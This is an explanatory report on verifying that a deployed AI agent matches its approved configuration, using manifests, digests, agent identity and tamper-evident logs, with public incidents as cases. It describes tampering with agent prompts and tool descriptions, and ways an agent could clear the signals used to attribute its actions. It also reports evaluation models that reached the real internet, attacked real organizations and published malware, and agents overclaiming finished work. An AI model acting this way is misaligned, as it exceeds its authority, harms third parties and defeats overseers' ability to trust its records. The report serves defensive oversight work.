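# Checking that a running AI agent is the one an organization approved

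## What an approved agent consists of and how a running one can differ

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task described in words by a user or another program. The model chooses an action, ordinary software performs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is finished. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and pay out money, and a careful company reviews an agent before letting it do any of this. The company approves a particular model with particular instructions and powers. A month later, what runs under the same name can differ from what the reviewers saw, and people can't tell from the name alone.

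Software has always changed after approval, but agents make the problem harder, partly because much of what steers them is text and settings that people can alter without touching the program, and partly because nobody can list in advance what an agent will do. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) contrasts agents with conventional services. An engineer can find a conventional service's outgoing calls by reading its code, but an agent's calls don't exist until the model composes them. Because reviewers can't list an agent's actions, they have to approve the agent itself, and their approval covers only the agent as reviewed.

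### The parts of an agent

The model is the trained network that generates the text. Many organizations rent it from a provider and reach it over the internet, so they have the model's name but not the model itself. The system prompt is the set of instructions that the software puts before every conversation. Tools are functions the model can call, such as a database search or a payment. Each comes with a plain-language description that the model reads when choosing which tool to use. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that editing a tool description changes an agent's behaviour without changing any code or package version, and that conventional tools for checking software supply chains do not check these descriptions.

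The software around these parts consists of the framework that runs the loop, the libraries it depends on (its dependencies), and usually a container image, a single file that packs the program together with what it needs to run. Permissions determine which systems the agent can reach and what it can do in them. Policy narrows these permissions further, for instance by capping an amount, and it works best when applied at an enforcement point, a component outside the agent that allows or refuses each action before it takes effect. The environment is the machines the agent runs on and the network connections and data available to it.

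Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes from earlier work that the software feeds back to the model. The memory changes whenever the agent works, so an organization can approve the rules for what goes into it and how long notes stay there, but not the notes themselves.

The agent's configuration is everything in this list that the organization sets. The authorised baseline is the configuration the organization approved, recorded so that someone can compare a later state with it. Drift is any departure of the running configuration from that baseline, whatever the cause.

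This report uses an invented example throughout, in which an online retailer approves an agent to handle refund requests. The agent uses one fixed version of a provider's model, one system prompt, and three tools for looking up an order, issuing a refund and sending an email. The policy caps each refund at $200, and anything larger goes to a human clerk. An enforcement point in front of the payment service applies the cap. The prompt also states the cap, so that the model does not promise customers more than the agent can refund. The agent keeps notes on each open case, and the software deletes them when the case closes.

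### Digests, signatures, certificates and credentials

Comparing a running agent with its baseline relies on a few tools from cryptography, all of them much older than AI agents.

A digest is a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from data of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the input is one sentence or a whole container image. The same input always gives the same digest. If someone changes "$200" to "$2,000" in the refund agent's prompt, the new digest looks unrelated to the old one. Finding a different text with the same digest as the approved prompt would take on the order of 2^256 attempts by brute force, far more than any computer could make. So the retailer can store 64 characters and later check whether a prompt of several pages is identical to the approved one. The retailer can't tell from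 the digests what changed or whether the change matters, because adding a space changes the digest as completely as adding a zero.

A digital signature ties data to a key. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private one kept secret and a public one given to anyone who needs it. Signing software typically computes the document's digest and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the document has changed or if a different key made the signature. A successful check shows that someone with access to the private key signed this exact text, but that person could be a thief who copied the key. Signatures also do not expire by themselves, so a signed approval of last year's prompt still passes today unless the signed text includes an end date and the checker enforces it.

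A public key is a long number, and the person checking a signature needs to know whose it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a given public key belongs to a given name until a given date. Whenever a web browser opens a secure connection, it checks the issuer's signature and the dates on the site's certificate, and it makes the site prove that it holds the matching private key. A certificate for "refund-agent" works the same way, and it ordinarily contains nothing about the prompt or the model behind that name.

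To gain access to another system, an agent authenticates, or proves its identity, by presenting a credential: a key, a certificate, or a token (a string that a server accepts as proof). Some credentials are long-lived secrets that an administrator pastes into a settings file. Oswal and Cadeddu use a stricter kind, known as workload identity. The platform issues a credential that expires within minutes, based on properties it observes that a running program cannot choose for itself, such as where it runs and under which account. This is a real improvement over a password, which can stay useful for years after someone copies it.

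Authenticating an agent does not establish what it is made of. If someone replaced one of a refund agent's libraries yesterday, the agent would still hold a valid credential, the enforcement point would still allow its requests for refunds under $200, and the log would record each one correctly. Oswal and Cadeddu describe such a record as "an accurate account of a compromised thing behaving legitimately". In an appendix, they follow a support agent's email of a summary to another company through identity check, authorization and signed log, and conclude that every step would run identically if a dependency had changed the day before. They work for Aurite AI, which builds such a control system, and they concede that their own does not yet check an agent's composition when it authorizes an action. Their paper reports a design and its state of completion, not measured results, but this conclusion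 does not depend on measurements because it follows from what each step takes as input.

### Ways of coming to differ

The most innocent kind of drift is an approved update that nobody recorded. Suppose the retailer's support manager approves a new paragraph in the prompt about holiday returns and an engineer installs it, but the baseline still contains the old text. Although the running agent is the one the organization wants, any comparison with the baseline will show a mismatch. Staff who see enough of these mismatches will learn to ignore the report.

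An agent looks the same from outside after an unreviewed edit. For example, when the refund queue grows one Friday, the engineer on duty might raise the cap from $200 to $500 in the live settings, meaning to put it back on Monday. *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for builders of agents, gives similar examples: a manual tweak in one environment, a guardrail flag changed during an incident, and an experimental override that nobody reverted. It also notes that teams let such edits through by treating system prompts and guardrail settings as low-risk and skipping the approval they would require for code, although a prompt edit can alter behaviour just as much. AWS gives no figures on how often any of this happens.

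Some changes happen outside the organization. The provider may change the model it serves under the same name, or the company that runs the email service may rewrite its tool's description. In either case, the retailer's own files still match the baseline.

Dependencies fall in between, since other people write them but the retailer's own systems install them. Suppose the refund tool uses a library for handling currencies, and the build process fetches the latest release each time. A new release might round amounts differently or, worse, contain code that copies customers' addresses, added by an attacker who has taken over the library. Oswal and Cadeddu stress that the team checks the components once, at installation, and relies on that check for every later request, although an automatic update can replace a component in the meantime.

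Tampering is drift that someone causes deliberately and without authority. For example, an intruder with an administrator's password might edit the description of the refund agent's email tool so that the model sends a copy of every order to an outside address. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, lists this technique as AML.T0081 in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, attackers may rewrite the system prompt, replace the knowledge sources an agent consults, change the settings of its tools, or switch off security controls such as the requirement that a human confirm a harmful action. The technique is attractive to attackers because the changed configuration file remains after the agent restarts and affects every agent that shares it. An intruder who tricked the refund agent in a single conversation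 would have to start again in the next one. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, lists the technique but does not yet link it to the files and systems it affects.

Finally, the environment can be wrong from the start. The retailer keeps a test copy of its agent that should issue refunds through a dummy payment service, but someone connects it to the real service. The copy then issues refunds with real money, even though its model, prompt, tools and policy all match the baseline.

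These classes describe causes, which a comparison does not reveal. Raising the cap to $500 produces the same mismatch whether an engineer did it by mistake or a thief did it deliberately. Two public cases show how hard it can be to determine the cause, even afterwards.

### Grok's prompt, May 2025

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and a version of it replies to posts on the social network X. In mid-May 2025, it began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the X response bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had circumvented xAI's code review process for prompt changes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering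 for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the company had reversed the change by 15 May.

xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could read and comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would staff a team around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

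VentureBeat noted that xAI's statement gave no names and no technical detail about what had changed or how the change had got past the approval process. The motive is also unknown, so outsiders can't tell whether this was sabotage or a careless experiment, though by xAI's account the edit was deliberate and unauthorized. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that an earlier unapproved prompt change, in February, had made Grok suppress sources critical of Musk and President Trump, and that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, had blamed an employee. When users asked Grok what had happened in May, its replies confidently described a "rogue employee", but a model's replies about its own prompt are generated text, not independent evidence.

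If an employee can edit the live prompt without going through the review process, reviewers won't see the edit. Comparing the live text with the last reviewed text would reveal the change however it was made, provided that someone ran the comparison often and the employee could not also alter the reviewed copy.

xAI's published prompts did not reliably show what instructions Grok was running. On 7 July 2025 Grok began posting antisemitic material. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that xAI traced this to an update in what it called an upstream code path. NDTV quoted the company as saying that the cause was independent of the underlying language model and that the update had been active for 16 hours. The model had therefore stayed the same while the software around it changed, adding instructions that included the words "You tell it like it is".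 The programmer and writer Simon Willison reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. People at xAI were updating that record by hand, and he urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically when it went live.

Published prompts can also be incomplete by design. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a non-profit's comparison of AI companies, found in November 2025 that xAI's repository covered Grok 4, Grok 3, the bot on X and some other uses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the prompts for its consumer apps without the tool descriptions, and did not publish prompts for customers who use its models through its programming interface. Such pages show what a company has chosen to record, but they don't establish that the live system uses the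 same text.

### Test machines with an open network, 2026

The second case concerns the environment. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can break into computers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide secret information on a machine in a simulated network and ask the model to retrieve it. Some of these exercises ran in environments built by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that in six runs the models had reached the open internet and gained access to the systems of three real organizations. In four of those runs, a model attacked a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that then ran on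 15 real systems.

The test machines had internet access, although Anthropic intended it to be off. The models and the prompt were the intended ones. The models ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its released products, but this was deliberate, since the tests measure what a model can do without them. The prompt said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. A digest of the prompt would have matched the approved text even though the statement about internet access was false.

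How the setting came to be wrong is less clear. Anthropic wrote of both "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and a misconfiguration. A misconfiguration means that the machines departed from an agreed setting, whereas a misunderstanding suggests that the two companies never shared a baseline, in which case neither could have found the error by checking the machines against its own understanding of the set-up. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that internet access was "unintentionally made available" and promises a clearer process for documenting each exercise's set-up and agreeing it with customers, which at least partly fits a misunderstanding. Neither company has published which network rule was wrong, who set it or when. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University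 of Surrey, who complained that Irregular's post contained nothing an outside reader could falsify.

An environment can also change without anyone editing it. Irregular says its engineers picked a company name they believed was fictional and missed the real domain. The firm adds that new websites appear all the time, so a name that is safe when engineers design an exercise may later belong to somebody.

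The open connection went unnoticed for months. Anthropic began to look only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the three incidents within two days. It missed a fourth, from January, which it disclosed in September after widening the search to about 481 million transcripts. In that incident too, the prompt said there was no internet access, but the machines had it. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports that the model also tried eight times to quit the exercise and could not, because of a second fault. OpenAI has said that a misconfigured Irregular environment let its models onto the public internet as well. Testing every network path before the first run would have taken little work compared with those searches, and Anthropic lists it among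 the steps that could have surfaced the problem sooner.

The network setting does not fully explain the incidents. In July Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had been told they were in a simulation. By September it had withdrawn part of that description. After replaying sections of the transcripts with altered evidence, its researchers concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted signs of the real internet in whatever way let them carry on. The prompt also failed to state which systems were in scope. Because that defect was in the approved text, comparing the running agent with the baseline would not catch it. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges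 that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration, and says that it now asks its partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first sentence remains a valid instruction if the network turns out to be open.

The retailer is in the same position on a smaller scale. Tonight its agent will refund someone $180, with a valid credential and under the cap. The retailer would need evidence that the agent issuing the refund is the one it approved. The evidence it already has is in its logs.

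## What an agent's name in a log establishes

A typical line in the retailer's logs reads "refund-agent issued a refund of $180 at 14:02". An auditor or someone investigating a customer complaint can learn very little from it. The name might have come from a certificate that the payment service checked, or from a string that a developer typed into the logging code. The retailer may run five copies of the agent at once, and the line doesn't show which one acted. It could have been a test copy that somebody connected to the real payment service. The line also omits the agent's model, prompt and tools, and doesn't show who approved the agent, or whether anyone did. The refund cap at 14:02 could have been the approved $200 or an unapproved $500 set by an engineer, since both allow a refund of $180. Even "issued" is ambiguous, because some software writes such a line when it sends a request and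 some only when the payment service confirms the refund.

### Where the name comes from

A name in a log is weakest as evidence when the model writes it. If the agent ends each case with a summary and the software copies that summary into the log, the name "refund-agent" is text the model generated. It doesn't rule out that another agent wrote the summary, or that this agent wrote it while following instructions hidden in a customer's email.

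An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts. Whoever launches the program sets the value, so taking the agent's name from it rules out a mistake by the model. But anyone who can launch a program can supply a false name, including an agent that can run commands.

A header is a labelled line that a caller attaches to a network request. Oswal and Cadeddu warn of an easy mistake, in which the agent's framework forwards a name in a header and the enforcement point reads it, so the agent chooses its own identity. A header is more reliable when a trusted component in front of the payment service replaces whatever the caller sent with a name it has verified, but then the evidence is that component's check rather than the header.

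With a shared service account, the payment service checks a secret, which rules out callers who never had it, but it cannot tell apart the callers who do. If the refund agent, a nightly report and two engineers' scripts all log in as "payments", all their actions appear in the log under that name. Lending the agent a person's account is worse because, as Oswal and Cadeddu point out, every later log then shows the agent's actions as that person's. An easy but partial remedy is to record how the name was established. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a technical report on an open-source recorder for agent runs, describes audit records with a field showing whether the identity came from a shared token, an individual credential or another organization's login system. The security team can then tell a shared token from a named user.

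The name in a log is stronger evidence when the agent has its own credential and uses it to prove its identity as it connects. In mutual TLS, both the client and the server prove their identities with certificates when they set up an encrypted connection. When a refund agent connects to a payment service this way, the service takes the agent's name from the certificate and ignores any name in the request, so another caller can't pass as the refund agent just by claiming its name. Any program with a copy of the agent's private key can still pass, whether a thief stole the key or somebody copied the key file into a second container.

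Workload identity deals with most of this, since a program running elsewhere doesn't receive the credential and a stolen copy expires within minutes. It requires a helper program beside every agent to fetch and renew credentials. Oswal and Cadeddu count an extra container, a shared volume, a registration entry and a deployment change for each agent, and call this the largest obstacle to adoption they have met. The retailer can then tell that the refund request came from a program running where the refund agent is meant to run, under the refund agent's account, but not which prompt that program had loaded or which model it was calling.

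### Telling an agent from an engineer in AWS logs

Real systems often pass a name through several of these sources, and a strong one late in the chain can hide a weak one at the start. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) gives an example in which coding agents run on engineers' laptops and use the engineers' own access to AWS. CloudTrail, the AWS log of activity in a customer's account, therefore shows the engineer's name whether the engineer or the agent acted. Steele wanted an administrator who finds a storage bucket missing to be able to tell whether an agent deleted it and, if so, in which conversation.

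His program runs on the laptop and fetches the AWS credentials. It first looks for environment variables that coding agents set when they launch a tool. Amp, Claude Code and Codex each leave an identifier for the current thread or session. The program sends what it finds to an identity service, which puts it in a signed token. A new AWS feature then copies this information from the token into CloudTrail. The weak point used to be the laptop, where an agent could alter the program to make it report a human. App Attest, which Apple brought to the Mac with macOS 27, lets a server verify that a message came from an unmodified copy of a given application. The program also keeps a private key in a protected part of the Mac's hardware, where other applications cannot use it.

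The CloudTrail event that Steele prints includes the agent's name ("amp"), the session identifier, the laptop's serial number and a field called "agent_evidence" with the value "env". The last field shows that the tool based the agent's name on an environment variable. Cryptography protects the tool's finding after the tool makes it, but doesn't protect the variable the tool read. Steele concedes that a malicious agent could launch the tool with a clean environment and detach it from its parent process. The unmodified tool would then report no agent, and the signature on the token would still be valid.

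Steele considers this acceptable because agents generally don't hide, and because he designed the tool to improve operations rather than to restrict anything. This is a fair defence of the log, but a weaker one of an access rule he also proposes, which would let an engineer read certain files but refuse the engineer's agent. Under that rule, an agent would have something to gain by clearing the variable, and the detection was not built to resist that. The code is also only a demonstration, written entirely by an AI, and Steele has not reviewed it closely.

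### Whether the log is unaltered, complete and true

Even if the name is reliable, the retailer still has to trust the log that contains it. People who call a log "tamper-proof" often fail to distinguish between whether anyone has altered it, whether anything is missing, and whether the entries were true when written.

Alteration is the part that cryptography handles well. In a hash chain, the software computes a digest for each entry from the entry's own text and the digest of the entry before it:

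d(n) = H( d(n−1), entry n )

where H is the hash function. If somebody changes $180 to $80 in entry 500, d(500) changes, and so does every digest after it. A checker who recomputes the chain finds the break at entry 500. An intruder who can write to the database could recompute all the later digests as well, so the software also signs them, with a key that the intruder hopefully cannot reach.

The people who run the log may be able to alter it. Oswal and Cadeddu, who keep their signing keys in a service that never exports them, admit that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could rewrite history and sign it again. The chain lets anyone who holds an earlier export detect the rewrite by comparing the two versions, but it does not prevent the rewrite. The retailer could therefore send the latest digest to its auditor every evening. Any rewriting of yesterday's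 refunds would then be detectable, but today's could still be rewritten undetected until the next digest went out.

Signatures and timestamps also need outside support. As Seyedkazemi Ardebili writes, "Intact is not trusted". A valid signature proves that someone held a key, so NovaFabric also reports how firmly that key is tied to an identity, from "self-asserted" up to a certificate from an authority the checker recognizes. Anyone can set up a time-stamping service and sign whatever time they like, so NovaFabric marks a timestamp as unanchored unless its certificates lead back to one the checker has chosen to trust. The time in the refund line, 14:02, came from the machine's clock and has no such backing.

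Completeness is harder to verify. A hash chain reveals an entry removed from the middle, because the next digest no longer fits. But if somebody cuts off the last twenty entries, the shorter chain still passes every check, so the checker needs another source for how long the log should be. Older NovaFabric logs had a related flaw. They combined the entries' digests in pairs, level by level, into a single value called a root, and duplicated the last item whenever a level had an odd number. A log of entries a, b, c therefore had the same root as a log of a, b, c, c. The software now stores the number of entries with the root. Oswal and Cadeddu made a different mistake with their exports, which can cover a limited period. Every record in such an export may verify even though the export is not the entire log. Their completeness field used to indicate that an export was complete when this could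 not be determined, but it now gives "false" in that case.

A chain can't reveal that an entry was never written. By default, NovaFabric lets the agent continue when the recorder fails, so an important refund may go unrecorded. The system that Oswal and Cadeddu built refuses actions when its enforcement point is unreachable, so an outage there stops every agent it governs. The retailer has to choose between a possible gap in its records and delayed refunds. Neither design records a refund made with a payment key that bypasses the enforcement point. Comparing the log with the payment provider's statement would find that refund, and most finance departments already do something similar.

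The checks can also stop working. Oswal and Cadeddu found that one of their verifiers had checked nothing for fifty days while showing a ready status. It showed that status whenever there were no errors, and a disconnected verifier produces no errors. Including the number of entries checked in the past day would have exposed the problem on the first day.

These techniques cannot establish whether a log entry is true, because a signature covers whatever text arrives. If the agent writes that it emailed the customer when it did not, the chain preserves the false sentence. The system in *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) treats an agent's statement that it has finished a task as a claim, and closes the task only when a separate verifier finds the evidence that the task's definition requires. In one exercise on taking on a new supplier, the same small model's plan went through an ordinary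 workflow and through Salas's system. One of six claims of completed work lacked the required evidence. The ordinary workflow accepted that claim even after a round of self-review, while Salas's system kept the item open. Salas designed this single scenario and ran it three times, so it demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure how often agents make unsupported claims. Salas also acknowledges that if the model picks the wrong policy as the one that applies, the ledger will preserve that wrong judgement.

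The agent with a replaced library, the "compromised thing" in Oswal and Cadeddu's argument, is a harder case because the log entries about it can all be true. The log contains nothing about the library. If harm follows, Oswal and Cadeddu note, investigators cannot tell from such records whether the model chose badly, someone manipulated a tool description, or a dependency was compromised. They need other fields, filled in by something that could observe the agent's parts, because signing the same fields more carefully would not add that information.

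### Records by the agent and records of the agent

Two recent designs compare an agent's own account of its actions with an independent one. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes an Agent Execution Record, in which the agent notes at each step what it intended, which tool it called and what it concluded. The paper's example is an agent that diagnoses database failures. Because the agent fills in this record itself, the design adds three recorders. One copies every request and reply between the agent and its tool servers, one logs each shell command before it runs, and one logs changes to files. The agent can read these logs but not modify them. After the session, a script compares the two accounts and computes a fidelity score between 0 and 1, which partly reflects how many calls the agent omitted or invented. Comparing the inputs in the agent's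 record with the actual request also catches errors like one the paper describes, in which an agent reported searching in the Montreal region but had sent a request naming Ashburn.

Vispute and Kadam have planned an evaluation but report no results, so nobody knows how often the accounts disagree or how hard the recorders are to evade. None of the three recorders monitors network traffic, so if a script sent its own requests, the logs would show only the command that ran it. The recorders also can't verify the agent's stated reasons, because two runs can make identical calls for different reasons and leave the same logs.

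Each Agent Execution Record opens with the agent's version, its model and its prompt version, such as "rca-prompt-v7.2". The comparison script checks the steps but not these labels, which is a more serious gap for the retailer's purpose. If someone edited the prompt without changing the label, the agent could earn a perfect fidelity score while running the wrong prompt.

*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel et al., 2026) describes a research assistant with a notebook and a separate log. The agent records its hypotheses, methods and conclusions in the notebook. The application writes the log by monitoring the agent's actions, and records the tool, inputs, time, selected model, and a digest of each file read or written for each action. The company had a practical reason not to rely on the notebook, because AI judges in its earlier benchmark of nine leading models found overclaiming in 31.4% of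 assessments, more often than any other failure.

The most useful feature of this design is that it labels every link between an action and a file by the evidence for it. The link is "observed" if the application detected it directly, "inferred" if a neighbouring action might have caused the change, and "declared" if the only evidence is the model's own output. The software never upgrades a declared link. A reader can therefore tell how strong the evidence is for each part of the record, much as a reader of Steele's event can see "env".

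Brueckner and colleagues give the agent no tool that writes to the log, but the agent could presumably edit it with a command unless something else protects the file. The log is a text file in the project folder, and the agent runs commands with all the permissions of the researcher who started it. The log also omits the versions of the software libraries, the application itself and the written procedures that the agent follows. Brueckner and colleagues call the missing software environment the largest gap in their system. An investigator could use the log to establish exactly which file the agent changed, but not which versions of the software and procedures made up the agent at the time.

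### When two entries refer to the same agent

An investigator who has found the 14:02 refund will want to find the agent's other refunds, and needs a rule for deciding which log entries belong to the same agent. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) studies this problem for record systems in general and distinguishes a system's declared rule for when two records refer to the same thing from the rule its software applies. The two rules can differ for years without producing a contradiction or a gap in the records, because the software applies its undeclared rule consistently and each record is correct on its own.

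Suppose the retailer declares that two entries refer to the same agent if the same configuration was running for both. Entry A is the refund at 14:02. Entry B comes half an hour later, after a restart with no changes. Entry C comes after the engineer raises the cap to $500. The retailer's rule groups the entries as {A, B} and {C}. A search by name returns {A, B, C}. A search by process number, which changes at every restart, returns {A}, {B} and {C} separately.

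Case calls a field faithful to the declared rule if the system never uses it to separate records that the rule puts together. The process number fails this test because it separates entries A and B. The name passes because it separates nothing. The test ignores wrongly merged records because, Case argues, another field may still draw a distinction that one field misses, whereas no field can undo a split that the system has already made. That is sensible where other identifying fields exist. In a log that identifies agents only by name, however, entry C is grouped with the others despite its unreviewed change, which is the error the retailer most needs to catch. The retailer therefore has to check separately for wrongly merged entries, using all the fields in the log.

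Replacing the name with a digest of the configuration would cause the opposite problem, because the digest changes with every edit, however small. Case's main example is a version number that rises whenever anyone edits the text of a legal rule. The number is harmless for display or for tracing history, but it causes a fault once the software treats each new number as a new, unrelated rule, even though the editor only reworded a sentence. Similarly, if the retailer limited each agent to $5,000 of refunds a day and tracked the total by digest, correcting a comma in the prompt would reset the total.

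The retailer therefore needs a name that lasts through approved revisions, a digest for the exact configuration, and a written rule for when to use each. It can use the name to count refunds or trace a complaint back to the spring, and the digest to check whether the approved agent was running. Oswal and Cadeddu found that one agent needs different identifiers in the database, the audit log and the policy engine. They keep a fixed mapping between these so that an investigator can follow the agent through all three.

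### The refund line rewritten

An adequate entry for the same refund has more fields, and a reader can tell where each came from. The manifest digest is computed from the manifest, a machine-readable list of the approved parts. The approval record is a signed statement of who approved that manifest, for what purpose, under which policy version and until when. The values below are invented.

| Field | Value | Where it comes from |
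|---|---|---|
| Action | Refund of $180, order 7731, confirmed at 14:02 | The enforcement point saw the request and the payment service's reply |
| Agent and instance | refund-agent, copy 3 | The connection proved a workload identity |
| Manifest digest | 9f2c…41e7 | A checker compared the loaded files with the manifest's list |
| Measured by | config-checker, at 13:58 | The checker signed its result |
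| Approval record | No. 112, head of support, until 31 December | The approver signed it; the enforcement point looked it up |
| Policy version | Refund policy 7, cap $200 | The enforcement point applied this version |
| Requested model | The fixed version in the manifest | The retailer's software saw the outgoing request |
| Reported model | The same version | The provider declared it in its reply |
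| Log position | Entry 48,213, with the previous entry's digest | The logging software computed it |

Policy versions need to be protected from edits, which is easy to forget. If someone can edit policy 7 in place, you can't tell from its number what the cap was at 14:02. Oswal and Cadeddu had the same problem with definitions of actions, so they never alter a published version, and each record points to the version that governed it.

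Several of these fields are still claims. The provider supplies the reported model name, and it can point one name at different underlying versions. The requested model is better attested, but it shows only what the retailer asked for. The approval record proves that the head of support approved a particular manifest, but not that the agent was running it. The evidence for that is the manifest digest, which is a measurement only if the checker computed it from the files the agent had loaded. If the deployment software copied the digest from a settings file, it is a declaration, and the entry should label it as one. Even if the checker measured the digest at 13:58, someone could have changed the prompt in the four minutes that followed. Whoever administers the machine may also be able to show the checker an unaltered copy of the files, which is why some organizations want evidence signed by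 the hardware.

Readers also need the manifest, which is separate from the log, to interpret 9f2c…41e7 in the entry, and the retailer has not written the manifest yet.

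## Writing down the approved configuration

To compare a running agent with the approved one, the retailer needs a description of the approved one that software can read. Producing it takes six steps:

1. List every component that shapes what the agent can do, including the model and its settings, the prompt, the tool descriptions, the container image, the permissions, the policy and the network rules.
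2. Fix each component to an exact version, so that "the latest release" becomes one particular release.
3. Compute a digest of each component.
4. Write the names, versions and digests into one file, the manifest, in a standard form.
5. Compute a digest of the manifest.
6. Store the manifest and a copy of every component where the agent cannot write.

The copies are necessary because nobody can turn a digest back into text. Without them, the retailer might learn in June that its prompt differs from the one it approved in March and have no way to read the March wording.

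The retailer should build the manifest from the files that its reviewers read. If it used the live system, any unreviewed edits already in it would become part of the baseline and pass every later comparison. Software should do the copying, because a record that people update by hand can become outdated, as xAI's published prompts did.

AWS tells builders to settle on a source of truth first, because a running agent can't be checked reliably against approved settings kept in a wiki or someone's command-line history. It recommends describing machines and networks in files that software uses to build them. Prompts, guardrail settings and tool permissions often don't fit into such files, so AWS recommends a separate versioned store for them, with strict access controls and a written justification and sign-off for every change in production. In AWS's *Prompt and configuration lifecycle management*,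 each prompt moves through four states: draft, review, active and archived. The same guidance advises against embedding prompts in application code, because every change of wording then requires a full release of the program. However, changing a prompt inside a container image requires building a new image, while anyone who can write to a prompt store can change the agent's instructions directly, so the store's access controls have to make up for the lost protection.

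The agent must not be able to write to the manifest either. Otherwise, instructions hidden in a customer's email could lead the refund agent to alter both its prompt and the record of what its prompt should be. *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that extend their own software, is stricter and bars anyone who can write a change from authorizing it. An agent may edit a Makefile, a file of build commands, but only a human can approve it. The approval is a digest of the exact bytes the human read, so any later edit invalidates it. For the retailer, this means the engineer who rewrites the prompt should not also update the manifest.

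### One standard form

Developers often write manifests in JSON, a plain-text format made up of names and values. The same content can take many forms in JSON. These two entries both describe a refund tool with a cap of $200:

```
{"tool": "issue_refund", "cap": 200}
{"cap": 200.0, "tool": "issue_refund"}
```

A program reads the same tool and the same cap from either entry, but the bytes differ, so their digests differ too. Programs may reorder names or change the spacing when they save a file, so the retailer could get a mismatch just because someone opened the manifest in an editor and saved it again.

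The remedy is to rewrite the data in one fixed form before computing the digest. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define such a form for JSON. Their scheme removes the spaces between elements, sorts the names at every level, writes each number in a single way (4.50 becomes 4.5) and encodes the result as UTF-8, a common way of storing text as bytes. Both entries above become the following line, and so they have the same digest:

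```
{"cap":200,"tool":"issue_refund"}
```

Some harmless differences still change the digest. The scheme sorts names but leaves lists in their original order, so listing the email tool before the refund tool produces a different digest from listing it after. The retailer could sort its tools alphabetically before writing the list, but it should do so only if the order has no effect. The model reads the descriptions in order, which might influence its choice. The scheme also leaves text unchanged. The letter é can be stored as a single character or as an e followed by a separate accent, and the two versions produce different digests even though they look identical on screen.

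The opposite error, in which two different contents have the same digest, is more dangerous because it would hide a change. The scheme stores numbers with the limited precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, so 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 both become 9007199254740992. If the refund policy contained a 16-digit account number written as a number, someone might be able to change its last digit without changing the digest. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such long numbers as text, which the scheme does not change. They also forbid repeated names. In an entry such as {"cap":200,"cap":500}, a checker might read the first cap while the agent's software reads the second, so a program has to reject the entry before acting on the data.

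A standard form also separates what people read from what the software hashes. Rundgren and colleagues admit that their output, a single line with the names in alphabetical order, is awkward for people to read. Reviewers will therefore read a normal layout and rely on its conversion to the standard form. That is acceptable for a list of versions, but the wording of a prompt needs no conversion, so the retailer can follow *L3M* and hash the bytes that the reviewer saw.

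### One digest or many

The retailer's finished manifest has ten components. The labels D1 to D13 stand for digests, and the last column shows what happens after someone edits the email tool's description.

| Component | What the digest covers | Approved | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Requested version and settings | D1 | D1 |
| System prompt | Template, with its blanks unfilled | D2 | D2 |
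| Order tool | Name, description and inputs | D3 | D3 |
| Refund tool | Name, description and inputs | D4 | D4 |
| Email tool | Name, description and inputs | D5 | **D12** |
| Container image | The entire image | D6 | D6 |
| Permissions | Systems and operations open to the agent | D7 | D7 |
| Refund policy 7 | The $200 cap and the rule for larger refunds | D8 | D8 |
| Environment | Network rules and the payment service's address | D9 | D9 |
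| Memory rules | What the agent may note and when the software deletes it | D10 | D10 |
| Whole manifest | The list above, in standard form | D11 | **D13** |

The approved description reads "Sends an email to the customer named on the order". The edited one continues "and a copy to the archive address", followed by an address outside the company. The new text changes D5 to D12. Because the manifest contains the component digests, the overall digest changes too:

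D11 = H( manifest containing D1 … D5 … D10 )

D13 = H( manifest containing D1 … D12 … D10 )

If the retailer had stored only D11, it would know that something had changed but would have to search ten components to find it. With the component digests, it can go straight to the email tool and compare its current description with the approved one in the archive. The change is this easy to locate only because the retailer keeps the tool descriptions outside the container image. If they were inside it, D6 would change too, as would the digest of anything else that shared a file with the edited sentence.

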